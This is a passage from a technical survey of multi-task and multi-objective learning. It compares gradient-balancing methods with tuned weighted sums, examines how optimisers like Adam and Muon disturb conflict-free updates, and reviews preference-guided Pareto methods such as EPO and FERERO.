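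SDMGrad, from *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023), also uses independent samples, but it adds a multiple of a target gradient to the update. If the target is the average gradient, the update stays near the average, much as in CAGrad. Another method, SGSMGrad, does not assume bounded gradients.

None of this theory shows that gradient balancing beats a weighted sum. As Chen, Fernando and colleagues point out, fixed weights also lead to a Pareto-stationary point.

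### Avoiding conflict can cost accuracy on new data

A model that is Pareto-stationary on its training data may not be Pareto-stationary on new data. Chen, Fernando and colleagues therefore study three quantities. The optimisation error is the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients on the training data. The generalisation error is how much longer the shortest average is on new data. The third measures conflict avoidance as the distance between the actual update and the one MGDA would make with full gradients.

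In MoDo, the step size γ for the weights controls the balance between the three. With γ = 0 the weights stay fixed, and with a large γ the method behaves like MGDA. For non-convex losses, with step size α for the parameters, T training steps and n training examples, the bounds are of order

optimisation error: (αT)^(−1/2) + α^(1/2) + γ^(1/2)

generalisation error: (T/n)^(1/2)

Longer training lowers the first bound and raises the second. The best compromise gives a total of order n^(−1/6), the same as with fixed weights. But MoDo's updates approach MGDA's only if γ is much larger than α, which raises the optimisation error. The total is then of order n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data instead of 64 times. For strongly convex losses, halving the total takes 64 times as much data with conflict avoidance and 4 times as much with fixed or nearly fixed weights.

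The same tension applies to MoDo's entry in the table of remedies. The survey reports that MoDo both needs ε⁻² samples and stays within a bounded distance of MGDA's update, but with the step sizes that give ε⁻², the bound is a constant that does not shrink with more training. Making it shrink requires on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples.

All these figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that conflict avoidance makes models generalise worse. The experiments also suggest that it does, but they are small. On a two-parameter problem with three starting points, training with fixed weights got stuck from two of them. With γ = 0.01, MoDo reached the training data's Pareto front from all three, but one of the solutions did poorly on the true losses. With γ = 0.0001, it also reached the front and ended closer to the minimum of the average loss. On images of handwritten digits, longer training brought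 the updates closer to MGDA's and lowered the optimisation error, but raised the generalisation error. The three objectives in that experiment were different measures of the same classification error, so they probably conflicted very little.

Other generalisation results don't depend on the training algorithm. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that generalisation bounds for individual losses extend to many ways of combining those losses into one. A sharper result concerns the worst loss over m data distributions. Getting within ε of the best attainable worst loss takes on the order of (v + m)/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. Each extra distribution adds to the number of samples instead of multiplying it. The theorem applies to learning algorithms that may choose randomly among models, and it doesn't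 cover MGDA on a deep network.

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, connect generalisation to the shape of the loss. They treat the K training tasks as random draws from a larger population and add small random noise of scale σ to the trained parameters. With a single parameter, the expected excess loss on the population is approximately

s²/(2Kh) + σ²h/2

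where h is the average curvature at the best solution and s² is the variance of the tasks' gradients there. With s² = 1, a curvature of 0.01 makes the first term large and the second tiny, while a curvature of 100 does the opposite. Making gradients agree is therefore not enough to guarantee a low loss on new tasks, and neither is finding a flat minimum. The first term exists because the training tasks are only a sample, so the result is most relevant to models that will face new tasks. Most multi-task networks perform the tasks they trained on.

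### How Adam undoes a conflict-free update

Adam first averages the combined gradient with earlier ones:

m(t) = β1 m(t−1) + (1 − β1) d(t)

Adam averages the current update with past ones, usually giving the previous average a weight of β1 = 0.9, and then divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. For the gradients (1, 0) and (−4, 2) from the earlier example, ConFIG's update is (0.29, 1.22), and subtracting a small multiple of it from the parameters lowers both losses. If the previous average was (−1, 1), the new average is (−0.87, 1.02), and subtracting a small multiple of that raises the first loss.

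The division can do the same without momentum. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) gives an example with gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1). The update (1, −0.5) improves both objectives, but multiplying its entries by 0.1 and 10 gives (0.1, −5), whose inner product with the second gradient is −4.9.

The same paper measured how often this happens by training physics-informed networks on three equations, with two or three losses each. ConFIG gave the optimiser a conflict-free update at every iteration, so any conflict in the step actually taken came from the optimiser.

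| Optimiser | Momentum | Scaling of each entry | Steps that conflict with some objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | no | no | 0% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | yes | no | 51–86% |
| RMSProp | no | yes | 0–25% |
| Adam | yes | yes | 13–65% |

Momentum seems to do more of the damage than scaling, although each optimiser also followed its own path through the parameters.

The paper's remedy applies the correction after the optimiser has computed its step. It replaces that step with the nearest one that harms no objective to first order, and partly adjusts the optimiser's memory to match. This lowered the error in every setting, with a median reduction of 42% for two losses and 62% for three. Correcting Adam's step in this way, without gradient balancing, beat plain Adam in all ten settings and beat every uncorrected gradient-balancing method in four of them.

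Hattler and colleagues propose a simpler correction for ConFIG, which takes three lines of code. It compares the signs of the entries in Adam's step with those in ConFIG's update, sets the entries that disagree to zero, and enlarges the rest to compensate. Averaged over ten runs, the error fell by 30% to 35% on three equations compared with ConFIG and Adam alone. (The paper's text gives 19% to 28%, but its table of means supports the larger figures.)

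This correction guarantees agreement with ConFIG's update, but not with each objective's gradient. In the example above, a step of (1, 1) has the same signs as (0.29, 1.22), so the correction does not change it. Its inner product with the second loss's gradient, (−4, 2), is −2, so the step still raises that loss. Hattler and colleagues considered keeping only the entries that agree in sign with every gradient, which would guarantee agreement with all of them. But if signs were random, only about one entry in a thousand would remain with ten objectives.

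A step that raises one loss can still be useful, as the hump in f1 showed. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* acknowledges that its strict rule may exclude steps that would help later.

### Lower momentum helps Adam but not Muon

If momentum undoes the balancing, one response is to reduce the momentum. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Cityscapes with four gradient-balancing methods and three optimisers. AdamW is Adam with a separate term that shrinks the parameters. Muon averages the gradients with momentum, then adjusts each weight matrix's update so that its singular values are all approximately 1, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction it contains. The table gives Δm averaged over three runs, and lower values are better.

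| Optimiser | Method | Default β1 | β1 = 0.6 | β1 = 0.2 | β1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | MGDA | 7.3 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Adam | CAGrad | 12.4 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Adam | Nash-MTL | 24.9 | 22.6 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Adam | FairGrad | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| AdamW | MGDA | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| AdamW | CAGrad | 10.6 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| AdamW | Nash-MTL | 23.4 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 19.7 |
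| AdamW | FairGrad | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Muon | MGDA | 3.4 | 4.1 | 19.4 | 33.4 |
| Muon | CAGrad | −2.4 | 2.0 | 81.1 | 120.8 |
| Muon | Nash-MTL | −4.2 | 3.2 | 77.0 | 92.9 |
| Muon | FairGrad | 6.0 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 55.9 |

Under Adam, all four methods did better with no momentum (β1 = 0) than with the default, though several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Under Muon, all four did much worse with β1 at 0.2 and worse still at 0. Under AdamW, MGDA did worst with no momentum. The paper's summary, that a lower β1 "consistently leads to improved performance across all evaluated methods", is therefore wrong for Muon and for MGDA under AdamW.

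A likely reason is that Muon makes weak directions in the update as strong as the main ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can amplify noise, and without momentum, no averaging removes the noise first. Muon can also turn a conflict-free update into one that harms an objective. Suppose two objectives have diagonal gradient matrices with entries (1, −2) and (1, 3). A diagonal update with entries (12, 1) gives them gains of 10 and 15. Muon changes the update to (1, 1), and the gains become −1 and 4.

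Even so, Muon with its default momentum produced the two best scores in the table. Zhou and colleagues argue that Muon balances tasks by itself because it makes all directions of the update equally strong, so a task that dominated the strongest directions loses that advantage.

They also propose adjusting β1 at each step according to the angle between successive combined gradients. β1 is 0.9 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 0.1 when they are opposed. On Cityscapes, this brought FairGrad's Δm to 2.2, about the same as the 2.4 it reached without momentum. FAMO's Δm got worse, from 8.1 to 9.0. Their version for Muon, which also changes how the gradients are combined, scored −3.1, worse than the −4.2 that Nash-MTL reached with unmodified Muon.

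Momentum still helps against minibatch noise. In a two-parameter test by Zhou and colleagues, training without momentum oscillated and missed the Pareto front from some starting points. MoCo's tracking suggests that averaging each objective's gradient across steps before combining the gradients could give the same benefit. The combined update is then conflict-free with respect to the averaged gradients, as long as the optimiser adds no momentum or scaling of its own.

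## Do these methods do better than a well-tuned weighted sum?

Papers that introduce a gradient-balancing method often compare it with equal weights. Beating equal weights is weak evidence for the method, because the losses may have different scales, which better fixed weights could correct. Evidence since 2022 suggests that well-chosen fixed weights match gradient balancing on most benchmarks. Equal weights match it only when the network has enough capacity for all its tasks.

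### The 2022 case for the weighted sum

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into two languages. They chose a small network so that the languages would compete for capacity. They weighted the languages by sampling, so a language with a weight of 0.3 supplied 30% of the training examples. Nine sampling rates and six learning rates gave 54 models for each pair of languages. They compared these models with MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm, IMTL (the combination of IMTL-G and IMTL-L) and random weighting, and tuned the learning rate for each method.

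When the network learned French with Chinese or French with German, every specialised method reached the front traced by the weighted sums. In most runs their weights hardly changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. When the network learned French with Romanian, which had about 67 times fewer examples than French, the training losses again formed a front, but on new text a single uneven split of about 30% and 70% was best for both languages. The specialised methods settled on nearly equal weights and did clearly worse.

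On the Cityscapes street scenes, the weighted sums again formed the Pareto front, and the specialised methods fell short of it. The loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for depth, and most of the best models were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2, so equal weights would have been a poor baseline.

The comparison favours the weighted sum in one respect, because its translation fronts came from the best of 54 runs, while a method such as PCGrad had only six. Luck may therefore explain part of the position of the weighted sum's fronts.

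Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, defended even equal weights, provided that training includes standard regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the training data at the expense of new data. They used weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and early stopping (keeping the version that did best on validation data). No specialised method clearly beat equal weights on overlapping digits, the CelebA faces or Cityscapes.

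The result also held in reinforcement learning, on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. For these tasks, Kurin and colleagues stabilised training by storing more past experience and normalising rewards differently. With 50 tasks, a run with equal weights took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week. Every IMTL run crashed because IMTL's weights have no upper limit.

These experiments are weaker evidence that the methods perform equally well than they may seem. The main argument is that the confidence intervals overlap, but with three runs per method on CelebA, a moderate difference could go unnoticed. On Cityscapes, Kurin and colleagues chose the best epoch separately for each measure, so a method's scores on the two tasks may come from different points in training. This hides part of the trade-off the experiment was meant to measure.

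### Do specialised methods act as regularisers?

Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised methods help partly because they reduce overfitting. Gradient descent on an equally weighted sum stops only where the sum of the gradients is zero. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, and IMTL at an even larger set of points. Both may therefore stop before minimising the summed loss, which has an effect similar to early stopping. With more than two tasks, the random order in which PCGrad projects gradients adds noise, which may steer training towards solutions that work better on new data.

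They tested this idea on CelebA by removing all explicit regularisation. Equal weights and most specialised methods quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict did not stop the network from fitting all 40 tasks. Equal weights overfitted sooner, but early stopping made up the difference. Near the end of training, the summed gradient was largest under MGDA and IMTL, which fits the idea that they stop short of the minimum.

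The Romanian experiment counts against the regularisation explanation. The main problem was overfitting to the small Romanian dataset, and the specialised methods handled it worse than a good sampling rate did. Kurin and colleagues themselves call regularisation only a partial explanation.

### A front made of several surfaces

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) made a theoretical case against the weighted sum. It proved that even a very simple network can have dents in its Pareto front, which a weighted sum can't reach, as an earlier section explained.

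In their network, a shared linear layer turns the input into q features, and a separate linear output layer for each of k tasks makes a prediction from them. If q is at least k, all the tasks can reach their lowest loss together. The front is then a single point, and minimising the weighted sum reaches it with any positive weights. The tasks conflict only if q is smaller than k, a case called under-parameterised.

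With one shared feature, the geometry is simple. Let ŷᵢ be the vector of the best linear predictions for task i on the training data, and let s be a vector of length one that gives the direction of the feature's values. Apart from the error that no linear model can remove, the loss on task i is

‖ŷᵢ‖² − (ŷᵢ·s)²

The loss is lowest when s points along ŷᵢ or directly away from it, because the output layer can reverse the sign. As s varies, the inner products ŷᵢ·s trace out an ellipsoid. Squaring them removes their signs, which folds the ellipsoid into 2^(k−1) surfaces that cross one another, or four surfaces for three tasks. A balanced model can lie in a valley where surfaces cross. It may be Pareto-optimal, but moving along one of the surfaces lowers the weighted sum, so minimizing that sum cannot produce this model, whatever the weights.

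Suppose three tasks have best predictions of length one, and each pair has an inner product of −1/4. The attainable models include these four:

| Model | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best for task 1 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Best for task 2 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Best for task 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

No attainable model dominates the balanced one, but minimizing a weighted sum of the losses never selects it. For any choice of weights, the weighted sums for the other three models average 0.58, so at least one is below the balanced model's 0.64. If the inner products were +1/4 instead, a balanced model would have a loss of 0.5 on every task, and minimizing the equally weighted sum would select it.

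Hu and colleagues show that, with one shared feature, a weighted sum can reach the whole front if and only if we can reverse some of the vectors ŷᵢ so that no pair has a negative inner product. This is impossible in the example, because reversing one vector changes the sign of two inner products and always leaves at least one negative. For q = k − 1 features, the same condition applies to the entries of the inverse of the matrix of inner products. The "only if" part relies on technical assumptions about the shape of the front, except with three tasks. If the best predictions are random, the probability of meeting the one-feature condition falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

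With two tasks, reversing one vector is always enough, so a weighted sum reaches the whole front of this linear network. The theorem is therefore consistent with Xin and colleagues' translation and Cityscapes results, which all involved two tasks.

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues trained a linear network with one shared feature to predict three of the seven torques in SARCOS, a robotics dataset. These three tasks violate the condition. Models trained with 100,000 random sets of weights clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA, run on the full dataset until it converged, reached a balanced model in the middle, with consistent results from several starting points.

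This experiment shows that gradient balancing can reach a point that a weighted sum misses, but not that MGDA will generally find a balanced model. Hu and colleagues doubt that any single algorithm always will. They also propose choosing at random between two trained networks for each prediction, which fills in the dents in the Pareto front, as the coin toss between models A and C did earlier.

### Do large networks have the same problem?

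Hu and colleagues proved their result only for linear networks with one or k − 1 features, and they don't know whether it extends to ordinary non-linear networks. A large enough network may also have no trade-off between the objectives.

Having many parameters doesn't guarantee this, because the amount of data matters too. The CelebA networks could fit all 40 tasks almost perfectly, so their training losses had hardly any front for a weighted sum to miss. The translation networks had 120 million parameters but were trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and their training losses formed a clear front. The front of such a network could have dents, but no specialised method in the experiments went beyond the weighted sum's front.

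Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, later tested fixed weights on problems where the objectives compete more. They first trained a network with a gradient-balancing method and recorded the weights it used, then trained a new network with those weights fixed from the start. The table gives Δm with this report's sign convention, so lower is better.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights taken from a balancing method | Best specialised method |
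|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits, 2 tasks | 8.95 | 3.25 | 2.14 |
| Cityscapes, 3 tasks | 5.31 | −0.15 | −0.57 |
| QM9 molecules, 11 tasks | 135.7 | 53.66 | 53.62 |

The fixed weights closed 84% of the gap on the digits, 93% on Cityscapes and nearly all of it on QM9. Most of the benefit therefore came from having suitable weights, not from changing them at every step. The recorded weights had also stabilized late in training.

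However, fixed weights were less reliable on QM9. Weights recorded at the balancing method's best learning rate gave a Δm that varied between about 50 and 95 across runs, so Gama and Grassi used weights recorded at a lower learning rate. Obtaining the weights also required a full gradient-balancing run, so the approach does not save compute when training a single model.

### Equal weights fail when capacity is short

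Gama and Grassi also made Cityscapes harder in stages. They began with two tasks and seven classes of object, much like the 2022 studies, and found no real difference between IMTL and equal weights. Reducing the shared network from 50 layers to 18 didn't change this. IMTL did better than equal weights when they added a third task, separating individual objects, and the gap grew when they raised the number of classes to 19.

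In *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Kirchdorfer, Amiri Elyasi and Stuckenschmidt (September 2026) compared 13 balancing methods, with a tuned learning rate for each, and found no significant difference between them overall. They trained three types of network on nine datasets of business process records to predict the next activity, the time until it happens and the time left until the whole case ends. They also found an effect of network size itself.

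Kirchdorfer and colleagues then cut one network from three convolutional layers to one. Equal weights had done about as well as the best method in the larger network but were among the worst in the smaller one. On one dataset, the small network's Δm was 4.2 with equal weights and −20.7 when they divided each loss by its current value. This simple loss-balancing rule amounts to training on the logarithms of the losses. Nash-MTL also did well, but the result doesn't show that a small network needs gradient balancing. They searched over fixed weights on only a few of the smaller datasets, where the search did no better than the other methods, and then dropped it because it took too much compute.

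The two studies probably disagree about network size because shrinking a network makes tasks compete only if it becomes too small for them. Eighteen layers may have been enough for two easy tasks on Cityscapes. In *Forest-Chat* (2026), a system that detects and describes changes in images of forests, the choice of balancing method also made little difference. Equal weights beat uncertainty weighting by only 0.3 to 0.5 points at marking the changed areas, and a method for resolving gradient conflict was unnecessary on most measures.

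### Tuning can matter more than the method

Published results for the same method on the same data vary widely. Xin and colleagues collected CelebA error rates from five earlier papers, and those for MGDA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. In their own carefully tuned tests, the error was 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. The range of published MGDA results is more than eight times the largest difference among the three methods in those tests.

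Some of the earlier papers may have reported validation results, which are too optimistic if the same data were also used to decide when to stop training. For the weighted sum, Xin and colleagues measured an error of 8.73% on validation data and 9.23% on test data. That difference is larger than the gap between the weighted sum and MGDA.

Coarse searches over learning rates are another source of error. Researchers often try only three rates, each ten times the last, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated nine searches of this kind, each with a different starting value. The best result varied six to seven times as much between searches as it did between random seeds, the numbers that control the randomness in training. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore can't confirm a small improvement after such a coarse search. Kirchdorfer and colleagues used this spacing, so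 small differences between their methods mean little, although a gap of 25 points in Δm is harder to dismiss.

Chen and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that gradient balancing "usually" performs better than loss balancing. This does not contradict the 2022 results, because the comparison is not with a tuned weighted sum.

### Averages hide which task lost

A method can achieve a better Δm while making one task much worse. On one of the business datasets, dividing each loss by its current value gave a Δm of −43.5, far better than the −23.1 from equal weights. Compared with training a separate network for each task, it raised accuracy on the next activity from 17% to 41%, but it also raised the average error in the remaining time from 13.65 days to 16.47. Equal weights gave an error of 14.41 days, so they are the better choice for a user who mainly needs the remaining time. Kirchdorfer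 and colleagues recommend monitoring each task separately.

GradNorm caused a similar drop in performance in *Graph is a Substrate Across Data Modalities* (2026). It improved two tasks but lowered the score for finding relations between events by 2.93 points. The training loss for that task fell quickly, so GradNorm gave the task almost no weight.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how much each task counts in the evaluation. In the French and Chinese experiment, MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score, but lost to both when the languages counted equally. A well-chosen sampling rate beat all three methods in both cases.

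### Finding good weights in one run

In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) looked for signs during training that a set of weights is good. They trained networks on Cityscapes with 19 sets of fixed weights. The better sets gave the tasks' weighted gradients similar lengths, kept the condition number of the gradient matrix low and balanced the sizes of the losses. The angle between gradients had no clear relation to performance.

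AutoScale uses these signs to choose weights within a single run:

1. For the first 20% of training, it records each task's gradient and loss over blocks of 50 steps while the weights stay fixed.
2. After each block, it computes the weights that would have been best by one criterion, such as the lowest condition number, and uses them for the next block.
3. It averages the weights from the last ten blocks and keeps that average for the remaining 80% of training.

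Yang and colleagues compared AutoScale with other methods on Cityscapes, the NYUv2 indoor images and NuScenes. NuScenes is a large driving dataset on which the network detects objects in 3D and maps the road. The table gives Δm.

| Method | NuScenes, 2 tasks | Cityscapes, 3 tasks | NYUv2, 3 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 sets of fixed weights | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
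| AutoScale, lowest condition number | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |
| FairGrad | 0.67 | 0.65 | −6.35 |
| IMTL-G | 0.63 | 0.71 | −3.32 |
| Aligned-MTL | 3.25 | 0.16 | −4.88 |
| FAMO | 2.87 | −0.92 | −1.73 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |

The best fixed weights performed best on all three datasets, but they were chosen from 20 attempts, so the tuning budgets were unequal. AutoScale came close on NuScenes with only one run. According to the paper's text, AutoScale beat every specialised method on Cityscapes too, but FAMO has a better Δm there in the paper's results.

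Yang and colleagues also add up the percentage losses on the tasks that got worse and ignore the gains. On NYUv2 this total was 1.0% for FairGrad and 3.3% for the best fixed weights, which reverses their order. For FAMO it was 15.8%, all of it from estimating surface orientation, even though FAMO beat the separate networks on average.

AutoScale's success fits other evidence that balancing the sizes of losses or gradients provides much of the benefit credited to specialised methods. Fixed weights can balance these sizes, but they can't remove a conflict between gradient directions at a given point. If removing such conflicts were essential, the best fixed weights should have lost to the specialised methods more often.

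### Searching for weights or balancing gradients

In the AutoScale experiments, a FairGrad step took 2.4 to 3.3 times as long as a weighted-sum step. One FairGrad run therefore takes about as long as trying two or three sets of fixed weights, and a search over 20 sets takes as long as six to eight FairGrad runs. An AutoScale step took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as a weighted-sum step when AutoScale minimised the condition number, and at most 1.13 times as long when it equalised the gradients' lengths.

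A grid search becomes impractical as tasks are added. If one weight is fixed and each of the others can take five values, two tasks need 5 training runs, three need 25 and eleven need almost ten million. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* instead proposes population-based training, which trains several networks side by side and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. This needs far fewer runs than a grid search but still more than one. Gradient balancing also slows down as tasks are added, but only roughly in proportion to their number.

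The extra computation could also be used to train a larger network. In the translation experiments, MGDA slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second, and its front was better for both languages. Xin and colleagues consider this a better use of the computation, although a deeper network also takes more computation every time someone uses it.

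For a single balanced model, a first step that takes little compute is to correct the scales of the losses, for example by taking their logarithms, and then compare a few sets of loss weights task by task. Gradient balancing is more attractive if there are too many weights to search and the network is small enough that computing the separate gradients is practical. A sweep over weights also produces several models, which is useful if users want a choice of trade-offs.

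## How can training produce several models with different trade-offs?

Training with different weights in a weighted sum of the objectives gives several models, but they may cluster together on the Pareto front, and none can lie in a non-convex part of it. Other gradient methods try to control where each model ends up on the front. Some train one model for each preference vector in a given list, while others train all the models together and push them apart.

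### Why repeating MGDA is not enough

Running MGDA from several random starting points can fail to produce different trade-offs. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* on a problem with two losses and a concave front, and all ten runs ended near the middle of the front. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses 100 times, with random weights, reached only the two ends.

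This is probably because MGDA lowers every loss with a positive weight at the same rate, so the difference between two losses hardly changes as training approaches the Pareto front. Untrained networks also tend to start with similar losses. For two tasks with ten classes each, both losses start near log 10 ≈ 2.3 in every run, so the runs end at similar trade-offs.

With small steps, MGDA also never raises a loss, so it may be unable to reach part of the front from a given starting point. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021) conclude in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* that a method must be able to raise some losses to reach a chosen trade-off from any starting point.

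### Keeping each model in its own sector

Pareto multi-task learning, or Pareto MTL, treats the preference vectors u1, …, uK as directions in the space of losses. All of them have length one. They divide the space into sectors, and model k must have losses that are closer in direction to uk than to any other vector:

uj·f(θ) ≤ uk·f(θ) for every j

Training first applies MGDA to the violated constraints alone, until the model enters its sector or reaches a step limit. It then applies MGDA to the losses together with any constraints that are close to being violated. The constraints need no extra backward passes because each is a combination of the losses.

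Each sector allows a range of trade-offs. Suppose the three vectors point in the directions (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). In the two-quadratic example, the sector for (0.8, 0.2) contains every θ from 1.14 to 2, and where training ends in that range depends on the starting point. Covering the front with narrower sectors requires more vectors, and the number grows quickly with the number of tasks. If five models cover the front for two tasks, three tasks need 25 and four need 125. Lin, Zhen and colleagues also found that very narrow sectors could make the models worse. When one loss was 50 times as large as the other, most of the models ended up near one end of the front.

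In their driving experiment, a network estimated the position and orientation of a car's camera. Three vectors gave models with position and orientation errors of 7.29 m and 2.34°, 7.72 m and 2.16°, and 8.41 m and 1.77°. Each of the three weighted-sum models was worse on both measures than at least one of these models, although three sets of weights is a very small sweep.

A range of trade-offs on the training losses may not carry over to new data. In one experiment, training a larger network on pairs of clothing images until its losses were close to zero still produced models with different trade-offs on those losses, but separate single-task networks had higher test accuracy than all of them.

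### Reaching an exact ratio of losses

Exact Pareto optimal search, or EPO, looks for a Pareto-optimal model that satisfies

α1 f1 = α2 f2 = … = αm fm

A larger αᵢ therefore means a smaller loss. With the vector (0.8, 0.2), f2 must be four times f1, which gives θ = 2/3.

At each step, EPO chooses a target a for the gains, meaning how much each loss should fall. If the products αᵢfᵢ are unequal, the target brings them closer together, which may require some losses to rise. Once they are equal, the target lowers every loss in proportion to its size, which keeps them equal. EPO then finds the combination of gradients whose gains come closest to the target:

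minimise over β: ‖GᵀGβ − a‖², with every βᵢ between −1 and 1

The columns of G are the gradients, and the update is Gβ. Unlike MGDA, EPO allows negative coefficients, so it can move along the front. At θ = 1.5, the two products are 1.8 and 0.05. MGDA stops there because the point is Pareto-optimal, but EPO lowers f1 and lets f2 rise until θ reaches 2/3. Mahapatra and Rajan also use EPO to trace a front, starting from one trained model and saving others on the way to a new vector.

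In a test on a problem with 20 parameters and starting points far from the requested trade-offs, EPO reached all four trade-offs in 80 iterations, while Pareto MTL reached the Pareto front in only two of four runs after 200 iterations.

EPO can return a dominated model if no model on the front has the requested ratio. Suppose task 1 has an error that no model can remove, so that f1 = θ² + 1. The front now runs from (1, 4) to (5, 0), and f2 is never more than four times f1 on it. The vector (9/11, 2/11) requires f2 to be 4.5 times f1. According to Mahapatra and Rajan, EPO then finds the point where the requested ratio meets the boundary of the attainable losses. Here that point is θ = −1/7, with losses of about (1.02, 4.59). Both losses are higher than at θ = 0, where they are (1, 4).

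Weighted Chebyshev MGDA (WC-MGDA) avoids this by minimising the largest product αᵢfᵢ, which is the Tchebycheff function with an ideal point of zero. It gives the same solution as EPO if the front contains the requested ratio, and otherwise it gives θ = 0 in this example. Because it minimises the Tchebycheff function, it converges slowly. EPO also needs non-negative losses, so a user has to shift any negative ones first.

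### Treating the preference as a constraint

*PMGDA* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2024) measures how far a model is from the user's preference with a function h(θ). If the user wants an exact ratio between the losses, h is the distance from the loss vector to the line through the origin along the preference vector. When h is zero, PMGDA takes an MGDA step that leaves h unchanged to first order. Otherwise, it lowers h at a rate that is at least a set fraction of the fastest possible, while keeping any rise in the losses as small as it can.

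The same procedure works for other preferences. For example, a user could ask for f1 between 0.5 and 1 and f2 below 2, and h would then be the distance to that region. PMGDA is slower than minimising the Tchebycheff function because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

*FERERO* (Chen, Saif and colleagues, 2024) lets the user write the preference as equations or bounds that are linear in the losses, such as f2 = 4f1 or f1 ≤ 0.5. The user can also change what counts as an improvement. In one experiment, a step had to lower both f1 + 2f2 and 2f1 + f2, so it could raise one loss by 1 if it lowered the other by more than 2. Allowing such steps lets FERERO move along a front, as EPO does.

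The practical version of FERERO adjusts its gradient weights by one small step per iteration. With full gradients, doubling the number of iterations halves the proven bound on its error if the gradients met during training satisfy an extra assumption. Without that assumption, halving the bound takes 64 times as many iterations.

They also fine-tuned a speech recogniser for English and Chinese while constraining the difference between the two languages' losses. The word error rates were 5.4% for English and 4.9% for Chinese, compared with 6.8% and 5.9% for a weighted sum. The comparison included only one weighted sum, so better weights might have narrowed the gap.

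### One vector, several meanings

The table shows which models the vector (0.8, 0.2) selects for the two quadratics. For Pareto MTL, the other vectors again point towards (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8).

| Method | Requirement | θ | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | smallest α1 f1 + α2 f2 | 0.4 | (0.16, 2.56) |
| EPO and WC-MGDA | α1 f1 = α2 f2 | 0.67 | (0.44, 1.78) |
| PMGDA | f1/α1 = f2/α2 | 1.33 | (1.78, 0.44) |
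| Pareto MTL | losses closest in direction to the vector | 1.14 to 2 | (1.30, 0.74) to (4, 0) |

With a weighted sum or EPO, the objective with the larger number matters more, whereas with PMGDA and Pareto MTL it may have the larger loss. In the driving experiment, for example, the vector (0, 1) gave the best position estimates, although position was the first objective. To convert a vector from EPO's convention to PMGDA's, a user can take the reciprocal of each entry and rescale the results to sum to one. With two objectives, this swaps the numbers.

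### Do the vectors beat a sweep over weights?

Chen, Saif and colleagues compared the hypervolumes of the models' losses on three datasets in which each image combines two smaller ones, and the network has to classify both. The hypervolumes are in hundredths, and higher is better. XWC-MGDA is a version of WC-MGDA.

| Images | Weighted sum | Pareto MTL | EPO | XWC-MGDA | FERERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
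| Two digits | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Two items of clothing | 6.75 | 5.90 | 6.02 | 6.77 | 7.76 |
| One of each | 3.63 | 3.03 | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.82 |

The weighted sum beat Pareto MTL on all three datasets and EPO on two of them. FERERO did best on two datasets, but its lead is uncertain because the other methods' scores come from an earlier paper and may reflect different training conditions. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether a method reaches the requested ratio, which is the main purpose of EPO.

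On the same kinds of images, Mahapatra and Rajan found that the weighted sum did worse than both EPO and Pareto MTL. However, they gave every method the same learning rate and number of epochs. They explain that conflicting gradients partly cancel in a weighted sum, so its steps were shorter and it made less progress. A higher learning rate might have fixed this, so the result is weak evidence about which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach.

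### Training the whole set together

Hypervolume, the size of the region of losses that a set of models dominates, can also serve as the training objective. Suppose two models have losses (a1, a2) and (b1, b2), where a1 < b1 and a2 > b2. With the reference point (R, R), their hypervolume is

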